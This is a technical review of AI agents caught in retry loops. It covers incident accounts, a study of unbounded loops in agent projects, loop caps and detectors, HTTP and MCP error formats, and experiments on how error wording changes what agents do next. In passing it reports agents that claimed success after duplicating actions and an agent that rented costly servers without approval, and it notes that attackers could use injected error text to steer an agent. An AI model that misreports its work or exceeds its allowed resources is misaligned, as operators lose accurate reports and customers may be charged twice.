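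Wu also reports a duplicate schedule entry caused by ordinary code rather than the model. A program compared the computer's actual schedule with the jobs the system should have and corrected any differences, but it left a duplicate entry. The duplicate came back three times, until Wu restricted the program to only report differences.

The software around a model can loop as well. *How Two Bugs Made Our CEO Agent Relaunch Every 2 Seconds* describes a failure at agent.ceo, which runs a hierarchy of agents. Two bugs caused the agent that assigns work to all the others to start a new session every two seconds. No session lasted long enough to read the inbox, so the other agents sat idle. A new session normally starts without the previous session's history. If that was true here, even a very capable model could not have noticed the repetition.

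These first-hand accounts give causes for the incidents, which makes them more useful than reports that give only the size of a bill. However, they come from the people who built the systems. Wu classified the incidents with Anthropic's Claude, which had helped build the system and also drafted the paper, and no independent person checked the classification. It also excludes any failures that nobody has noticed yet.

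### A large bill without a retry loop

In May 2026, an operator set an agent to scan DN42, an experimental network that hobbyists run. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent rented five servers from AWS, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The bill reached $6,531.30 within 24 hours, and the operator asked the community for donations to pay it. AWS later reduced it to $1,894.

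Cross attributes this bill, which was smaller than the one in the ledger incident, to oversized servers and the lack of any cost ceiling or human approval. That explanation doesn't involve a failed call or a misread response. Waxell, a vendor of software for controlling agents, adds that the money went on computers the agent had set up, not on calls to the model. Rented servers cost money for as long as they run, so the bill would have kept growing even if the agent had stopped. A loop detector would have found no loop, and the operator would have paid for all five servers even with idempotency keys.

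An investigator who sees only the bill cannot distinguish the two kinds of failure. Suppose an agent tries to get one large server, reads "request timed out" four times and retries each time, although every request succeeds. It also ends up with five servers. To tell this apart from a bad choice of size, the investigator needs a record of the agent's requests and the replies it read.

### Which incidents come to light

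Operators discover many of these cases through charges, which can take time to appear. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, reports that AWS's activity log records the start of a server within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. An operator who watches only the bill therefore sees the activity about a day late, whereas the ledger agent did all its damage in less than an hour.

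Duplicates are even less likely to surface this way, because they usually harm someone other than the company that runs the agent. A loop of model calls shows up on that company's bill. A second $400 charge to Acme adds almost nothing to the bill, and may even look like extra revenue until Acme complains. The agent is also unlikely to report the problem, since the agents in Li's experiment usually reported the task as completed after duplicating something. None of the incidents above is a confirmed case of an agent charging a customer twice, sending an email twice or releasing the same software twice. Such cases could easily go unreported, so their absence is weak evidence that they are rare.

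Commercial interest also affects which stories circulate. PolicyLayer's *The Anatomy of a Wallet Drain* is subtitled "How One Logic Loop Cost $100k", but it describes the event as "hypothetical (but all too common)". Waxell sells controls for agents, and Churchill follows the ledger story with a description of Workloft's own safeguards. A company that sells spending limits has more reason to publicise a runaway bill than a customer has to report a duplicate email, though this doesn't make Waxell's or Churchill's account false.

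Collecting more of these stories would not give a rate, because none of them includes a count of the runs in which an agent met the same error and handled it well. Better reports could still show more about causes. Wu recommends that every incident report state how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. For a repeated action, investigators would also need the exact text the agent read before each attempt and the service's record of which attempts took effect.

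## Unbounded loops found in the source code of agent projects

Researchers can check a program's source code for anything that would stop a runaway agent, so they can look for dangerous loops before those loops cost money. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 public agent projects on GitHub and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 of them.

They call the fault an infinite agentic loop and define it as a feedback path that keeps triggering "costly or state-growing actions without an effective stopping bound". A feedback path leads the program from the result of one step back to an earlier step. Model calls and tool calls are costly, and state-growing actions add to what the program carries into the next round, usually the conversation history. A bound is a limit such as a maximum number of turns, a timeout or a budget.

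The ordinary agent loop is a feedback path, and it becomes a fault when only something unpredictable, such as the model's output or a tool's result, can end it. Such a loop is called unbounded even though it may end after two rounds on most days.

### A web search that can repeat without limit

One of the loops is in bisheng, an open-source project that includes code for calling Moonshot's models. Each response from the model has a finish reason, a label for why the model stopped writing. As long as the label is "tool_calls", the code calls the model again.

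When the model asks for a web search, the code adds the request and a tool message to the history, then sends the history back to the model. The model will usually write an answer after a few searches, but if it keeps asking, the code doesn't limit the number of searches or the time, and each round uses more tokens than the last. The loop also repeats if the model asks for a different tool, but in that case the code adds nothing and sends the same history again.

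This loop is easy to overlook because it is inside a wrapper, which is code between the program and the model. The rest of the program makes what looks like a single model call and waits for the answer.

### How the analysis works

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, which analyses code without running it, for Python projects that use any of eight agent frameworks, including CrewAI, LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Searching these projects for loop statements can miss some loops, because a developer can also create one in LangGraph by connecting two parts of a program to each other, or in CrewAI by allowing one agent to delegate to another.

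IAL-Scan first translates all of this into a common set of facts, including model calls, tool calls, additions to the history, conditions for continuing and limits. For bisheng, the main facts are a loop, a model call, an addition to the history and an exit that depends on the finish reason.

It then connects the facts in a graph and looks for groups in which every item leads, directly or through others, to every other item. It keeps a group if the agent can reach it and it contains an action that is costly or makes the state grow. It drops familiar harmless loops, such as code that pages through a list of results.

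Finally, IAL-Scan checks whether a limit covers the whole path. Suppose one agent writes drafts and a second sends them back until it accepts one. A cap of ten turns on the writer limits the work on each draft but not the number of drafts, so IAL-Scan would not count that cap as a bound on the outer loop. It also doesn't count bisheng's exit as a bound, because the model controls that exit.

These steps produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then read a code excerpt for each candidate and rejected those it judged harmless, which left 74. Two of the researchers checked the 74 independently, agreed on 94.6% of them and settled the rest by discussion. They confirmed 68, a precision of 91.9%.

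### What the loops do

Hou and colleagues sort the confirmed loops by pattern:

| Pattern | Loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries with no limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls with no limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents with no turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loop with no effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that restart the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation, evaluation or nested runs | 5 | 4 |

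LiteRAG has a typical retry loop. The code asks a model for a plan and tries to parse the answer. If parsing fails, it discards the error and makes the same model call again, with no limit on attempts. When the model returns nothing usable, an assistant published by NVIDIA adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and tries again, so the history grows with each failure.

All 68 loops lack a strong bound, almost by definition. The narrower causes are more informative, and a loop can have more than one. In 28 loops a tool's result controls the retry, in 26 the model's output determines when the loop stops, and 23 have no exit.

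Sixty-five of the loops could run up API charges and tie up the model service. Nineteen could fill the context window, and five could use up the request quota of an outside tool. The researchers inferred these consequences from the code. They mention repeated side effects as a danger, but their breakdown has no category for loops that could, for example, charge a card or send an email on every round.

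The paper reports no responses from the projects' developers, so "confirmed" means only that the reviewers found nothing in the code that would reliably stop the loop. A confirmed loop may never have run out of control.

### Why high precision can hide missed loops

In all six false alarms, IAL-Scan found a real feedback path but failed to connect it to the limit that bounded it. In one, a setting elsewhere capped tool calls at two. In another, a default limited the loop to three iterations. A third was a conversation between agents that always ended after two turns.

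Precision is the share of reports that are correct, so it doesn't account for loops the tool missed. A tool that correctly reported one obvious loop and missed a thousand others would have 100% precision.

To look for loops that IAL-Scan had missed, Hou and colleagues also searched the 264 projects with candidates using the coding agent Codex and using GPT-5.5, which read files one at a time. They reviewed 239 places that only Codex or GPT-5.5 had flagged and found seven more real loops. IAL-Scan had therefore found 68 of at least 75 loops in those projects, or at most 91%.

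That figure is probably too generous for the whole collection, because the 264 projects are those where IAL-Scan had already found something suspicious, and neither alternative searched the other 6,285. The alternatives were also unreliable. Codex found only 50 of the 68 known loops, and it ran out of time or hit an error in 75 projects.

GPT-5.5's filtering also misses some loops. In three runs with the same settings, IAL-Scan produced the same 340 candidates, but the filter kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops. With a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, it kept only 41. The 47 affected projects make up 0.7% of the collection, and the true share is probably higher.

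The study also excludes loops in which the program has a working limit but the agent makes no progress before reaching it, as when the Gemini-CLI agent kept failing to edit a file. Analysis of the code alone could not distinguish these runs from ones in which the agent uses every call well, because the same code produces both. The study counts missing limits, so a low count is weak evidence of how often agents get stuck.

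### What the built-in limits count

Most frameworks let developers cap the number of steps an agent takes, for example with max_iterations in LangChain's older AgentExecutor or max_iter in CrewAI. Hou and colleagues found that developers may leave such limits out, switch them off or put them in the wrong place.

The OpenAI Agents SDK uses max_turns to cap the number of turns in a run. A turn is one model call and any tool calls the model requests. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a run that exceeds the cap ends with an error unless the developer has supplied a fallback answer. Tessl's *Core Agents*, a third-party guide to the SDK, lists the default as 10 turns.

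LangGraph's recursion limit counts super-steps, which are rounds of its scheduler, rather than model calls or tool calls. LangChain, which makes LangGraph, documents a default of 25. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a question on LangChain's forum, nirgi was puzzled that an agent with a limit of 50 had made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without reaching it. Another user explained that all the tool calls the model requests at once run in a single super-step. A simple agent alternates between a model step and a tool step, so the default allows about 12 model calls but doesn't limit how many charges or emails each tool step can include.

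The default is low enough to interrupt legitimate work. LangChain's help page *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* warns that complex programs may reach the limit naturally, and its example raises it to 1,000, which allows about 500 model calls. If each useless round adds 500 tokens to the history, as in the earlier example, a stuck agent would send roughly 60 million tokens of repeated material before the cap stopped it, compared with about 36,000 under the default.

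A setting may also fail to take effect. On the same forum, rkauf's post *Increasing recursion limit on deployment* describes a limit of 100 that worked on the developer's own computer, while the deployed version still stopped at 25. That agent stopped too early, but if a developer had lowered the limit, the same failure could let the agent run too long.

A step cap stops any loop that increments its counter, but it misses loops that run inside one step. In bisheng, a cap in the surrounding program would count one model call while the wrapper made hundreds. A cap on each run also doesn't stop a program from repeatedly starting new runs, as agent.ceo's did every two seconds.

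LangGraph accounts for 23 of the survey's 68 confirmed loops, more than any other framework, but this result is hard to interpret because LangGraph stops runs after 25 super-steps by default. Some of the 23 may be loops inside a single step, which the limit would not stop. IAL-Scan's rules count a default limit as a bound when it covers the loop, but the paper does not explain why this limit would not cover loops between steps. A few of the "infinite" loops may therefore end at the default limit.

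### Rules that look for repetition

A detector can stop a stuck agent sooner than a cap by checking for repetition. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* describes one in an open-source toolkit for coding agents. The detector is on by default and flags an agent after four identical action-result pairs, three errors from the same action, or six cycles of alternation between two action-result pairs.

OpenHands treats two calls as identical only if the tool's name, the content of the call and the thought that the model wrote with it all match. An agent that rewords its thought each time could therefore repeat the same call without matching the rule. The results have to match too, so if an agent keeps charging Acme and each success message contains a new charge number, no two call-result pairs are identical.

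OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* describes a different rule, which developers have to switch on. It counts calls with the same inputs, whatever the results, even if the agent uses other tools in between. Five identical calls made at once count as one, because the model wrote them all before it received any of their results. That is sensible for detecting a stuck model, but it means that five identical charges made at once would add only one to the count.

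Changing any input resets the count, so a loop goes undetected if each call has a new timestamp. A developer can prevent this by specifying which inputs to compare, such as the invoice number for Acme's charge.

The table compares a step cap with these two rules on six kinds of repetition.

| What the agent does | Step cap | Four identical calls and results | Same inputs, any result |
|---|---|---|---|
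| Requests the same list and gets the same answer | Stops it at the cap | Flags it | Flags it |
| Repeats a charge and gets a new charge number each time | Stops it at the cap | Misses it | Flags it |
| Rewords a useless search each time | Stops it at the cap | Misses it | Misses it |
| Checks on a deployment that is still running | Stops it if the wait is long | Flags it wrongly | Flags it wrongly |
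| Makes one model call that loops inside a wrapper | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Starts a background script that never ends | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Even a working rule may stop the agent too late to prevent duplicate writes. If Acme's charge goes through each time but the confirmation is lost, the agent gets three timeouts before the three-error rule applies, and by then Acme has paid $1,200. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection* also waits for the third identical call in a row. Lower thresholds would catch more duplicates but also interrupt more agents that are right to retry.

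When a repeated call is flagged, OpenRouter lets developers block it, stop the run or give the next turn to a stronger model. It warns that if the software blocks the call but never stops the run, the model can keep requesting it until some other limit applies.

### When stopping a loop causes a duplicate

Ending a run abruptly can lose the agent's work. LangGraph raises an error when it reaches its recursion limit, and nirgi notes that the program that started the agent does not get the unfinished work back. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user of OpenAI's software reports being unable to retrieve either the final output or the last tool result.

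Suppose the agent charges Acme, then gets stuck looking for the finance team's email address until the step cap ends the run. The operator sees only an error about too many steps and restarts the job. The new run has no record of the charge, so it charges Acme again unless it checks for an earlier charge or uses the same idempotency key.

The reply to nirgi suggests two ways to keep the record. LangGraph can save the agent's state after each step, so a developer can inspect it and resume from there. LangChain offers separate limits on model calls and tool calls that can end a run normally, with its history intact. The reply recommends setting these limits to suit the job and keeping the recursion limit well above them as a last resort.

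## How protocols and frameworks report tool errors to a model

Step caps and repetition detectors act only after an agent has begun to repeat itself. Whether an agent starts repeating itself depends partly on what it reads after the first failure. For example, a billing service reports a failure in one format, the tool's code translates it into another, and the harness puts the translation into a tool result. Details that matter for a retry can be lost at each step, and some harnesses repeat the call before the model reads anything.

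### HTTP status codes

Most online services reply over HTTP, the web's basic protocol, and every reply has a three-digit status code. Codes in the 400s indicate a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s indicate a problem on the server. The last column of the table applies the codes to a write such as Acme's $400 charge.

| Reply | Cause | Could a repeat help? | Did the write happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
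| 400 | The request is faulty | Only after a correction | Normally not |
| 403 | The server refuses the request | Not without new permission | Normally not |
| 408 | The full request never reached the server in time | Yes | Normally not |
| 429 | The client has sent too many requests | Yes, after a wait | Normally not |
| 500 | Something unexpected went wrong in the server | Perhaps | Unknown |
| 503 | The server is overloaded or under maintenance | Yes, after a wait | Normally not |
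| 504 | A relay got no timely reply from the server behind it | Perhaps | Unknown |
| None | The client stopped waiting | Perhaps | Unknown |

After a 500, the agent can't tell from the error whether Acme was charged, because the billing service can fail before it makes the charge or afterwards, while it prepares the reply. Li includes both cases in LIMBO, and the agent reads the same error in each. A 504 is ambiguous because the upstream server may still be working on the charge. According to the HTTP standard, which the documentation site parlov reproduces, a 504 means that a gateway "did not receive a timely response from an upstream server".

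A server sends a 408 when it hasn't received the complete request in time, so Acme has probably not paid. After a client-side timeout, the client has no reply, and Acme may have paid. If a tool's code reports both as "timeout", the model can't tell which one occurred.

A server can add a Retry-After header to a 429 or 503 response, which gives the client a time to wait before retrying. The header doesn't show whether a retry would duplicate anything, and waiting doesn't always help. In LIMBO, a brief overload and a lasting outage both return 503. The agent should wait and retry during the overload, but stop and report the problem during the outage.

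HTTP also has a rule about repeating writes. According to ApyHub's *What Is an Idempotent Request?*, clients should not automatically retry a non-idempotent request unless they know that retrying is safe or can detect that the original never took effect. A client can tell whether the rule applies from the method named in each request. The rule covers POST, which services commonly use to create a charge, but not GET, which fetches something and is idempotent.

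*Problem Details for HTTP APIs* (Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal, 2023) defines a standard machine-readable format for errors that need more explanation than a status code. API Evangelist's *Problem Details for HTTP APIs* lists its fields as type, title, status, detail and instance. A billing service could use them to explain that a card has expired or that an amount is too large. None of the five is meant to record whether a write took effect, although a service can add its own fields.

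### Errors and hints in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a server offers tools and a client in the harness calls them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026, separates two kinds of failure.

A protocol error means the request itself was unusable, for example because it named a tool that doesn't exist. It consists of a numeric code and a message. A tool execution error covers invalid inputs, broken business rules and failed calls to other services. It arrives as an ordinary result with the isError flag set to true and a text explanation. In the specification's example, the text explains that a departure date must be in the future and gives today's date, so the model can correct the call.

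Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), clients should pass tool execution errors to the model and may also pass on protocol errors. However, MCP's *Errors*, a guide for TypeScript developers, describes a protocol error as a response "the model never sees". An earlier proposal to MCP therefore reclassified invalid arguments from protocol errors to tool execution errors. If a server still reports them as protocol errors, an agent may never read why its arguments were wrong.

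If a billing company's service times out behind an MCP server, the server should report a tool execution error. The MCP specification describes these errors as feedback that models can use to "self-correct and retry with adjusted parameters". This is good advice when the model sent a wrong date, but it is risky when a charge may already have gone through, because the model could change the idempotency key and charge the customer twice.

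Sometimes the MCP server doesn't answer, and the client has to produce the error. Another page of the Model Context Protocol specification advises developers to make these local errors clearly distinguishable from the server's, but it does not yet define standard codes for them. Every MCP request also has an identifier, but it can't serve as an idempotency key because the specification requires a new one when the client resends a call with missing information the server asked for.

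An MCP server can describe its tools in advance with optional hints. The hint readOnlyHint marks a tool that changes nothing, destructiveHint marks one that may delete or overwrite things, and idempotentHint marks one that a client can safely call again with the same arguments. HTTP uses different methods for reads and writes, but MCP uses the same kind of request for every tool call, so a client depends heavily on these hints to tell reads from writes.

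According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, idempotentHint could let a client decide that retrying after a failure is safe. Without hints, the client should assume that the tool makes changes, may destroy something and is not idempotent. Many servers provide no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these cautious defaults.

The hints are only advisory. A server can mark a tool as read-only and then delete files with it, so clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it can't trust. According to the blog, hints can inform decisions, such as whether to ask the user for confirmation, but any guarantee has to come from other software.

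Even an accurate idempotentHint is too coarse for Acme's charge. The hint describes the whole tool, but a charging tool with an optional key is safe to repeat only when the call includes the key. The correct setting is therefore "false", and the client can't tell from it that a retry with the key would be safe. A group of MCP contributors plans to discuss whether to allow such annotations on individual tool results as well.

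### From an exception to a tool result

Anthropic's tool result format has an is_error flag that works much like isError. Both the flag and the result's text are optional, so what Claude reads depends on the developer's code. If that code catches an exception and returns the exception's text without the flag, Claude gets a failure labelled as a success.

Anthropic advises developers to include in error messages what went wrong and what to try next, as in "Rate limit exceeded. Retry after 60 seconds." HTTP sends the Retry-After value in a header, so the model sees it only if the tool's code copies it into the message. The model also needs a way to wait, such as the wait tool in LIMBO. Without one, an agent may call again a few seconds later. In the Chinese edition of its guide, Anthropic warns that Claude may call a failed tool again and tells developers to limit the retries in their loop.

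Each of Claude's tool calls has its own identifier, which the result must repeat. A harness could use that identifier as the idempotency key when it retries the call itself. But if Claude writes the call again, the new call gets a different identifier.

The OpenAI Agents SDK uses an error function to turn an exception into text for the model. According to CallSphere, a company that sells voice agents, the default function returns the error message as the tool result, and developers can replace it with their own. When a tool exceeds its time limit, the SDK cancels the tool's function and reports a failure to the agent. If the function has already sent a request to a billing service, cancelling it doesn't stop that request, so the agent may receive a failure report for a charge that went through.

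LangChain divides tool-error handling between two components. LangChain's *ToolErrorMiddleware* documents the first, which turns exceptions that the developer selects into error messages and lets all others stop the run. It never retries. LangChain recommends naming the type of exception instead of passing on its raw text, which may contain sensitive details. This is in tension with Anthropic's advice to be informative, because "TimeoutError" alone gives an agent very little information. A developer can follow both recommendations by writing a fixed explanation for each exception type.

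The second component reruns failed calls before the model reads anything. By default, LangChain applies it to every tool and retries all exceptions that it has not classified. The component handles exceptions from a function, not HTTP requests, so it can't follow HTTP's rule about methods unless the developer writes that check. LangChain's *toolRetryMiddleware*, which covers the JavaScript version, gives examples that retry after timeouts, network errors and status codes in the 500s, including the cases in which a write may already have happened.

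The source code reproduced in Supermodel Tools builds the final error message from the tool's name, the exception and the number of attempts. If a later attempt succeeds, the model receives only the successful result, as happened when Acme paid $800.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) leaves retrying to the model but encourages it. *Reflect and Retry plugin for ADK* describes an add-on that intercepts a failure, gives the model guidance on correcting the call and allows up to three retries, or four attempts in total. A Rust version, rs_adk's *reflect_retry.rs*, adds the error to the model's context and "asks the model to retry". This works for a misspelled argument, but if a charge went through and only its confirmation was lost, retrying could repeat the charge.

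When the retries run out, the Python version of Google's plugin raises the original error by default. The Go version returns a message instructing the model to stop using the tool, so the agent can still report the problem.

| Mechanism | Does it repeat the call before the model reads an error? | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's isError | No | The server's text |
| Anthropic's is_error | No | The developer's text |
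| OpenAI Agents SDK's error function | No | The error message, or the developer's replacement |
| LangChain's error component | No | The developer's text, unless the run stops |
| LangChain's retry component | Yes, up to two retries by default | One message after the last attempt |
| Google ADK's plugin | No | The error, with guidance for up to three retries |

A "no" in the table applies only to the mechanism listed. The network client underneath may still retry. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* recommends retries with growing pauses that handle transient errors "transparently", hiding them from the model. Hidden retries save the model a pointless decision after a failed read, but automatic retries made exactly-once success less common in Li's trials.

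Woo and colleagues surveyed these error handlers in October 2026 and found no controlled evaluation of any of them. The documentation is good evidence of what the handlers do by default, but it can't show whether they help.

### An audit of what MCP servers return

*Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) examines how much information ordinary software can extract from a failed MCP call without a language model to interpret the text. This matters because a harness that retries on its own has to decide before the model reads the result.

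Mehan randomly sampled 54 of the 16,699 code repositories linked to MCP's public registry. Fifteen advertised a publicly reachable server, and ten of those servers worked. A test program then provoked failures that would do no damage by calling tools that did not exist, passing arguments of the wrong type to tools that appeared to be read-only and, on some servers, sending invalid values of the right type. This produced 21 failures, of which ten came from missing tools, seven from wrong types, three from invalid values and one from a failed login.

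Mehan scored each failure on six questions, first using only typed fields, such as flags and numeric codes, and then using the text as well.

| What a client could determine | Typed fields only | Fields and text |
|---|---|---|
| The call failed | 18 | 21 |
| The broad kind of response needed, such as correcting the request or waiting | 8 | 19 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| What needs repair | 0 | 18 |
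| A complete repair, ready to carry out | 0 | 0 |
| When and whether a repeat is safe | 0 | 0 |

The server returned the same numeric code in all eight cases where typed fields indicated a broad response. Five of these involved a missing tool and three an invalid argument, so software could detect that the request was wrong but not which part to change. In the three cases that typed fields missed altogether, the text reported a failure but the result had no error flag. Google's plugin would not respond to such a result by default, and a detector that counts errors could miss it too.

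A model can read the text, so it is much better placed than the harness to identify a cause. The last two rows are zero even with the text, but the sample can't show how servers describe ambiguous writes. Mehan avoided creating anything or causing an outage, so none of the 21 failures was a timeout, a rate limit or a partly completed write. The sample is also small, Mehan scored it alone, and every server used a 2025 version of the protocol.

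Mehan found that the specification's July 2026 format for completed tool results has no standard field for a failure code, the item to repair, a recommended response, a retry delay or whether the call is safe to repeat. This is firmer evidence of a gap than server tests provide, because testing more servers would not change it. Mehan also examined 12 places in the sampled source code where servers construct errors. All 12 put the explanation in text. Five of them put structured data inside the text, but general-purpose clients have no agreed way to use that data.

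Developers have started to fill the gap separately. Mehan describes SERF, a proposal with fields for the category of error, whether a retry is possible, and when. AdCP, a protocol for advertising software, already defines an error object with types of recovery and limits on retries. A client built to read AdCP's fields may not find them elsewhere.

Mehan's prototype puts instructions for software in one part of the result and an explanation for models and people in another. It stops safely when the instructions are malformed or unfamiliar, but it still has to rely on the server's report of side effects or check that report against other records. So far it has run only in Mehan's own tests, and there is no second implementation to show whether different clients would handle the fields the same way.

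### One timeout, two messages

Suppose the billing tool gives up on Acme's $400 charge after 30 seconds. A typical tool result might contain only this:

```
Error: timeout
```

The agent can't learn from this error whether the request included a key, how to check for the charge, or how soon a check would be reliable. Some of that information may be in the tool's description or earlier in the history, but the agent has to find it and connect it to the error.

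The next message is an illustration written for comparison, not the output of an existing tool:

```
Outcome: unknown. No reply within 30 seconds.
The charge may have happened or may still happen.
Idempotency key: 7f3a, sent with this request, stored for 24 hours.
Repeat: only with the same key and the same details.
Status check: list charges for Acme, invoice 1107.
Read lag: 0 seconds.
Longest possible delay before the charge: not documented.
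```

After reading this message, the agent can resend the same request immediately, because the key prevents a duplicate charge. It can also list the charges first, but given the last line, it shouldn't treat an empty list as proof that the charge failed. Experiments are needed to test whether messages like this lead models to make better choices.

Writing this message doesn't require knowing what happened to the charge. The client can report how long it waited and which key it sent, and the tool's developer can get the other details from the billing company's documentation. The billing service can't send the message, because after a timeout there is no reply to put it in. Li's LIMBO tools come with a similar record, which lists the read that checks each write, its lag and an action that undoes the write. However, only the harness can see that record, not the agent.

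A wrong detail in an error message could do more harm than a missing one. If the first request was sent without the key, or if the billing company deletes keys after 30 minutes, an agent that followed the message exactly could charge Acme twice.

HTTP's problem-details format and MCP's tool results have no standard fields for an unknown outcome, the idempotency key used, the matching status check, the read lag or the longest possible delay. A developer can put this information in the text for a model to read, but a harness that retries automatically would need tool-specific code to use it.

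## Experiments on the wording and placement of error messages

An error message can be accurate and still lead an agent to the wrong next step. Woo and colleagues tested this by making the same tool call fail in the same way and changing only how they reported the failure to the model. They used 13 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and specified their analysis before collecting the data. They ran each model deterministically, so random variation between runs can't explain the differences in the results.

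### Five ways to deliver one error

In the first study, six models used simulated tools that only looked up information about flights, parcels, menus and the like. Each of the 60 scenarios ran with three kinds of error. The right next step was to repeat the call after a transient error, correct it after a fixable one and stop after an unrecoverable one.

A model reads a conversation as a series of messages, each labelled as coming from the user, the model or a tool. Errors normally arrive in a tool message. Woo and colleagues also tried a runtime note, which restates the failed call, its arguments and the error in a user message. They wrote one sentence of guidance for each kind of error. For a transient error, it told the model that "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." They combined these elements in five forms:

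| Form | Failed call and error | What the model reads in addition |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Stay in the history | Nothing |
| C1 | Stay in the history | Guidance at the end of the tool message |
| C2 | Removed | Note and guidance at the end of the user's request |
| C3 | Stay in the history | Note and guidance in a new user message |
| C4 | Removed | Note and guidance in a new user message |

The next table shows how often each model took the right step in the first study, which included C0, C1 and C2.

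| Model | Repeats after a transient error (C0 / C1 / C2) | Stops after an unrecoverable error (C0 / C1 / C2) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% / 43% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% / 8% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% / 98% / 100% | 2% / 10% / 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% / 23% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% / 97% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |

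When the error was left in the tool message, five of the six models retried the call after a transient error in at most 37% of cases. Not retrying a lookup is a failure too, because a second call would have found the answer. When Woo and colleagues let the conversations continue for up to five turns, Qwen3-8B completed none of the tasks with a transient error under C0 and 92% of them under C2.

A model that rarely makes another call after any error will do well whenever the right step is to stop, so the perfect stopping scores are less impressive than they look. Because the guidance in C2 names the right step, the 100% scores there show that the models follow an instruction, not that they can work out the step themselves.

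Moving the error into a note without any guidance made every model repeat the call in at least 95% of transient cases. But it also made two models call again when they should have stopped. Qwen2.5-7B's stopping rate fell from 100% to 30%, and Qwen3-8B's fell to 60%. The note seems to have made these two models more likely to call in general, and they needed guidance on when to stop.

### Newer models also give up early

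These models are small by current standards, but larger commercial models can also stop too soon. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. The agents could call the tools provided for each task but had no terminal, browser or clock. Xu and Wu replayed a task up to a chosen call, made that call fail, and continued from the same saved state with different error messages. The table shows how often the agents then completed the step, averaged over the five models.

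| Message after the failed call | Expired login | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 59% |
| The cause only | 82% | 5% |
| The cause and advice written for a developer | 45% | 6% |
| The cause and the tool to call next | 84% | 88% |

For the expired login, the developer's advice was to run a terminal command. The agents could not run commands, but they had a login tool, and the credentials were earlier in the conversation. GPT-6 Astra recovered in 75% of trials when the error message gave only the cause, but in 6% when it also gave the command, usually leaving the repair to the user. GPT-5.5's recovery rate fell less, from 76% to 58%, so a more capable model is not necessarily better at ignoring unsuitable advice.

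Agents recovered from the rate-limit error 6% of the time when the message advised "Wait before retrying," and 88% of the time when it told them to wait a few seconds and call a named tool again. However, the agents had no way to wait, and the simulated service accepted a repeated call immediately. A real service might have refused the call again, so stopping was more reasonable than these scores suggest.

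Messages like the unsuccessful ones are common. Xu and Wu examined error messages in 150 widely used MCP servers and found 30 messages that gave a next step for a rate limit. Twenty of them said to wait and retry, and none named the call to repeat. Anthropic's sample rate-limit message doesn't name the call either, although Xu and Wu did not test that wording.

The wording made little difference when the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing argument or an amount in the wrong format. The recovery rate with every message was within four percentage points of the rate with "Operation failed." The agent could find these mistakes by looking at its call, but it depended on the message to learn that its login had expired.

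Current models also make the opposite mistake. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Stop* that coding agents built on eight leading models often kept going after they met a lasting obstacle, such as a folder they could not write to. They also found that adding a tool for asking a person for help cut the share of runs that used up their whole budget from 34.0% to 6.7%.

### Why Llama kept calling

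Llama-3.1-8B did not stop after an unrecoverable error in any of the 60 scenarios under C2. In 55 of them, it called the same tool until it reached the turn limit. Woo and colleagues tried stronger wording, including "Do not call any tool again," but the model still stopped in none of the 60.

Restructuring the conversation made the model stop in 59 of 60 scenarios. The new structure kept the failed call and its error in the history and added a user message after them. Neither the failed call nor the added message was enough alone. The model stopped in only 2% of cases under C0, which keeps the failed call but adds no message. It never stopped in the second study under C4, which adds a user message but removes the failed call.

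Rewriting a conversation can break behavior that already works. The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases when the error arrived in the usual way, in 2% under C2 and in 100% under C3. A developer who tested C2 only on transient errors would have seen an improvement and missed the drop.

The second study compared C3 with C2 on new scenarios. C3 was 3.9 points better across seven models of 3 to 35 billion parameters and 5.3 points better across six larger ones. Without Llama-3.1-8B in the first group and Llama-3.3-70B in the second, the differences were −0.1 and −0.2 points. C3 is therefore about as good as C2 for most models, though it was 2.8 points worse for Qwen2.5-7B. Its main advantage is avoiding a severe failure in the Llama family.

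The effect of a message's label also varies between models. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning, presented an identical copy under another label and asked the model to check its work. On arithmetic problems, labelling the copy as a tool result raised the rate at which Llama-3.3-70B rejected the claim by 3 percentage points, while labelling it as a user message raised it by 60. For GPT-4o, the increases were 47 and 50 points. The experiment tested reasoning errors rather than failed tool calls, but it is another reason to test message placement separately on each model.

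Placing tool errors in a user message also creates a security risk. Models tend to give users' instructions more weight than text from tools, so an attacker who can write the error text might gain more influence over the agent. Woo and colleagues mention this risk but did not test it.

### From single decisions to whole tasks

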